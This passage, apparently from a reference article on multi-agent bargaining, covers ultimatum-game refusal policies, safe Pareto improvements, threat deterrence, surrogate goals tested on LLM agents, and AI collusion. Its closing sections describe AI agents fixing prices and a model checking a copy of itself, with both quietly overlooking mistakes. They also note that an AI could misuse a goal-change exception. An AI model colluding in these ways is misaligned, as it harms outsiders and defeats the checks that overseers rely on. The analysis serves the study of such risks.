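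A later reference page, *ultimatum game*, describes how an agent could do this by accepting at random. If the proposer would keep $9 and the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 9p. This is less than the $5 it could have had from a fair offer if

9p < 5, so p must be below 5/9, or about 56%.

If the responder accepts 55% of the time, the proposer expects $4.95 and the responder $0.55. The same method gives a limit for any split. In the table, the responder accepts exactly at the limit, where the proposer expects $5. In practice, it should accept a little less often than that, and even less often as the offers get worse, so that asking for more always lowers the proposer's expected payoff.

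| Proposer keeps | Highest chance of acceptance | Responder's average gain | Average amount lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Small disagreements therefore destroy fairly little of the money, while large ones destroy almost half of it. The proposer loses little compared with a fair deal, and the responder bears most of the loss. In return, the responder gives nobody a reason to make it unfair offers.

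The policy also helps in the opening example. If A insists on 8 for itself and 2 for B, B can accept just under half the time. A then expects slightly less than the 4 it would get from B's preferred arrangement, and B expects slightly less than 1. Both do better than if B always refused.

Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste while giving agents no reason to misstate what they want. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. Say the first agent thinks each should get 12, and the second thinks the first should get 11 and itself 13. The first then gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11.

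Under Armstrong's rule, though, an agent's own idea of fairness affects only what the other side gets. The agent loses nothing by making an extreme claim, so even slight spite could lead it to leave the other side almost nothing. Yudkowsky's version makes each side lose a little whenever it asks for more, which gives both a reason to moderate their claims.

Probabilistic refusal deters unfair offers only if proposers know about it before they choose. If the proposer can't read the responder's code and hasn't heard of its policy, a refusal just costs the responder $1. A single encounter can't reveal the policy either, since the proposer sees only one acceptance or refusal. The limits in the table may also be too generous if some other agents are more likely to accept unfair offers. Suppose most responders accept a 7 to 3 split 70% of the time, so a proposer expects $4.90 from it. If more than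 one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time, proposers will do better by offering everyone $3 than by splitting evenly. The other responders would have to refuse more often to prevent this.

Finally, the policy assumes a notion of a fair split that no one has derived from a formal theory of rational choice. A causal decision theorist would also object that once the $1 has been offered, accepting it is always better than refusing. A designer can avoid this objection by committing to the policy in advance, as with the constrained maximiser described earlier.

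### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Another approach is to try to reduce the damage from the disagreement without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who let representatives bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the representatives would have bargained. The principals don't have to agree on who should win or predict the outcome.

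In one example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each sends a representative, backed by an army, who can demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, the countries fight a terrible war. The countries could instead send their representatives without armies but tell them to treat a double demand as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with the same structure and payoffs, so they should make the same demands as before. The countries end up better off because a double demand no longer leads to war.

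| | Result with armies | Result without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war is 1/16. Avoiding war is then worth 4/16, or 0.25, to each country. But the countries can agree to the change without knowing this figure, because the change can't make either of them worse off.

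The argument needs several conditions:

- The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed rival.
- Representatives must never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does. With armies allowed, going unarmed is such an option, so the countries can assume it wouldn't have happened anyway.
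- Representatives must play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure.
- Each representative must really act as though a double demand were worth −3. If one secretly used the true payoff of 1, it would always demand the desert, and the other would probably hold back and get nothing.

An ordinary compromise is often harder to reach than a safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why using the game of chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will think it gains from tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to pretend it does. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because each driver will think the new game is better, whatever it believes about how the old one would be played.

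The paper also extends the method to cases where the original game has no harmless substitute for the crash. Suppose two drivers get −9 each if they crash, 5 and 1 if only one swerves, and 3 each if both do. They first play with tokens, committing to settle up according to the result. If the tokens show a crash, the drivers instead take one of the outcomes worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves them with −9 each. Their incentives are therefore the same as in the original game. But before playing, they sell the right to that payment and keep the price. If each would go straight one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and selling it for that amount raises their combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6.

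Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all their methods except the one with outside buyers on randomly generated games, 50,000 at each of seven sizes. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements possible in substantially more games than earlier methods did. It also tended to give the players more to disagree about. There may be several safe improvements, one better for A and another better for B, and the agents then have to agree on which to use, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

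*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) approaches this through renegotiation. Programs that can read each other's code bargain as they normally would, and if their demands conflict, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) 2026 research agenda on these methods, the proposal leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demand. In the opening example, A would get at least 4 and B at least 2, without either changing its principle.

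A less harmful fallback may encourage agents to demand more, just as insurance can make people careless. An agent should therefore join only if its participation doesn't change the other side's demands. CLR also points out that offering the fallback unconditionally invites exploitation. Checking what the other side would have demanded otherwise requires a lot of transparency, and it isn't clear how well these proposals work without it.

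### Threats and early commitments

An agent known to give in will attract threats. Suppose again that A can demand 60 and that carrying out its threat would cost A 20. If B gives in with probability y, A gains from the threat on average when

60y > 20(1 − y), which simplifies to y > 1/4.

B therefore has to refuse at least three quarters of the time to make the threat unprofitable. If B always refuses and A knows this, A has nothing to gain from making the threat.

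Refusing a threat can lead to large losses when it fails to deter A. A may not know B's policy, may not believe it, or may have committed to the threat before learning of it. Suppose a share e of those who would threaten an agent that gives in would also threaten one that refuses, and then carry out the threat. B loses an average of 100e by refusing, compared with 60 by always giving in, so refusing is better if e is below 60%. If the threatened harm were 10,000 instead of 100, e would have to be below 0.6%, which is why refusal is hardest to justify when the threatened harm is catastrophic.

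Sometimes an agent can deter threats while giving in nearly every time. In a different version of chicken, a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, −1 if it alone swerves, 0 if both swerve and −100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. If A commits to going straight, B can swerve 97% of the time and still leave A with slightly less than 2. The 3% risk is enough to deter A because a crash is so bad for A too. But B then expects about −4, mostly because of the possible crash.

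These policies work best when the other agent learns about them before it commits. Clifton explains that in the game of chicken, each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel, because the other will then have to swerve. AI agents may race to make commitments for the same reason. CLR describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but neither can check whether the other has done so until after a delay. Both may commit during the delay, and then neither can accept less, even though neither would have committed if it had known the other's policy.

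Clifton notes that transparency could make such races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business. Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. To give Alice a reason to prefer the harmless threat, Bob might also make the agent slightly less willing to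 yield to the original one.

The researchers tested this in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted language models to yield to both at the same rate. Explaining this goal in a prompt worked poorly. It worked better to use separate calls to the model to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version without seeing the original. Fine-tuning worked about as well on the threats, but it changed the model's behaviour more in other situations where money might burn.

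The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are very old, and newer ones would probably follow the prompt better. The tested models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might call the police or run its own advertisements. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A surrogate goal doesn't fix that, and it fails completely if Alice doesn't believe the agent cares about the burned money.

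CLR suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise the agent would set its demands while it had no stake in the resulting threats, so it would have less reason to keep them modest. A safety rule that forbids an AI to change its goals without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is able to answer. CLR suggests an exception for that case, but an AI that can decide when the exception applies might misuse it.

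### When cooperation harms someone else

So far, only A and B have been affected. Suppose each act of help in the helping game also takes 5 from an outsider, C. If A and B both help, they gain 2 each and C loses 10. The contracts, shared code and similar reasoning described earlier would all still lead them to help each other. "Safe" in a safe Pareto improvement also refers only to the parties to the deal. The countries in the desert example avoid a war, but the table doesn't include what the people living in the desert want.

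Hammond and colleagues call undesirable cooperation of this kind collusion, and treat it as one of the main ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside conflict and poor coordination. They discuss German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In areas with only two stations, profit margins rose when both used the software but not when just one did.

Newer experiments show how closely the skills of cooperation and collusion overlap. In CoopEval's pricing game, sellers cooperated by no longer undercutting each other. Customers weren't players, so a high score counted as a success whatever the effect on them. In a real market, the same contracts could amount to price-fixing. Competition between models, which raised cooperation in CoopEval, could also favour the best price-fixers. The incidents Perrault and Wilder discuss suggest that models may also cooperate with one another without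 being asked.

Agents that reason alike could collude in ways that are very hard to detect. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If each copy would like lenient treatment, and each takes its own leniency as evidence of the other's, both may overlook mistakes without exchanging any messages that a human could find. This is the same reasoning as in the third view, but here it could harm the people who rely on the checks.

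An AI agent deciding when to decline to cooperate can't refuse every agreement that leaves an outsider worse off. A firm that signs a better supplier takes business from the old one, and the workers who strike together in the Concordia contest's labour setting harm their employer. If the agent instead added up everyone's gains and losses, it would reject the arrangement that takes 10 from C to give A and B a total of 4, but it could allow a large group to take from a small one whenever the total was positive.

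Levine and colleagues' contractualist test seems better here, provided the agents count outsiders among the parties. They would ask whether the people affected could reasonably accept a general practice of making such agreements. Customers would have little reason to accept price-fixing. Employers and workers might both accept rules that allow strikes, because the same rules also limit strikes. An agent that can't work this out could at least be suspicious of a deal that depends on keeping outsiders ignorant, or that defeats a check its principal relies on. In those cases it should decline and, if it can, tell its principal.

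An agent that refuses like this may lose a profitable deal, and rivals that don't refuse may do better. Developers therefore can't leave this entirely to each agent's judgement. They could, for instance, use a different company's model to check an agent's work. That would probably weaken the link between the agent and its checker, but models from different companies also resemble one another, so some link might remain.
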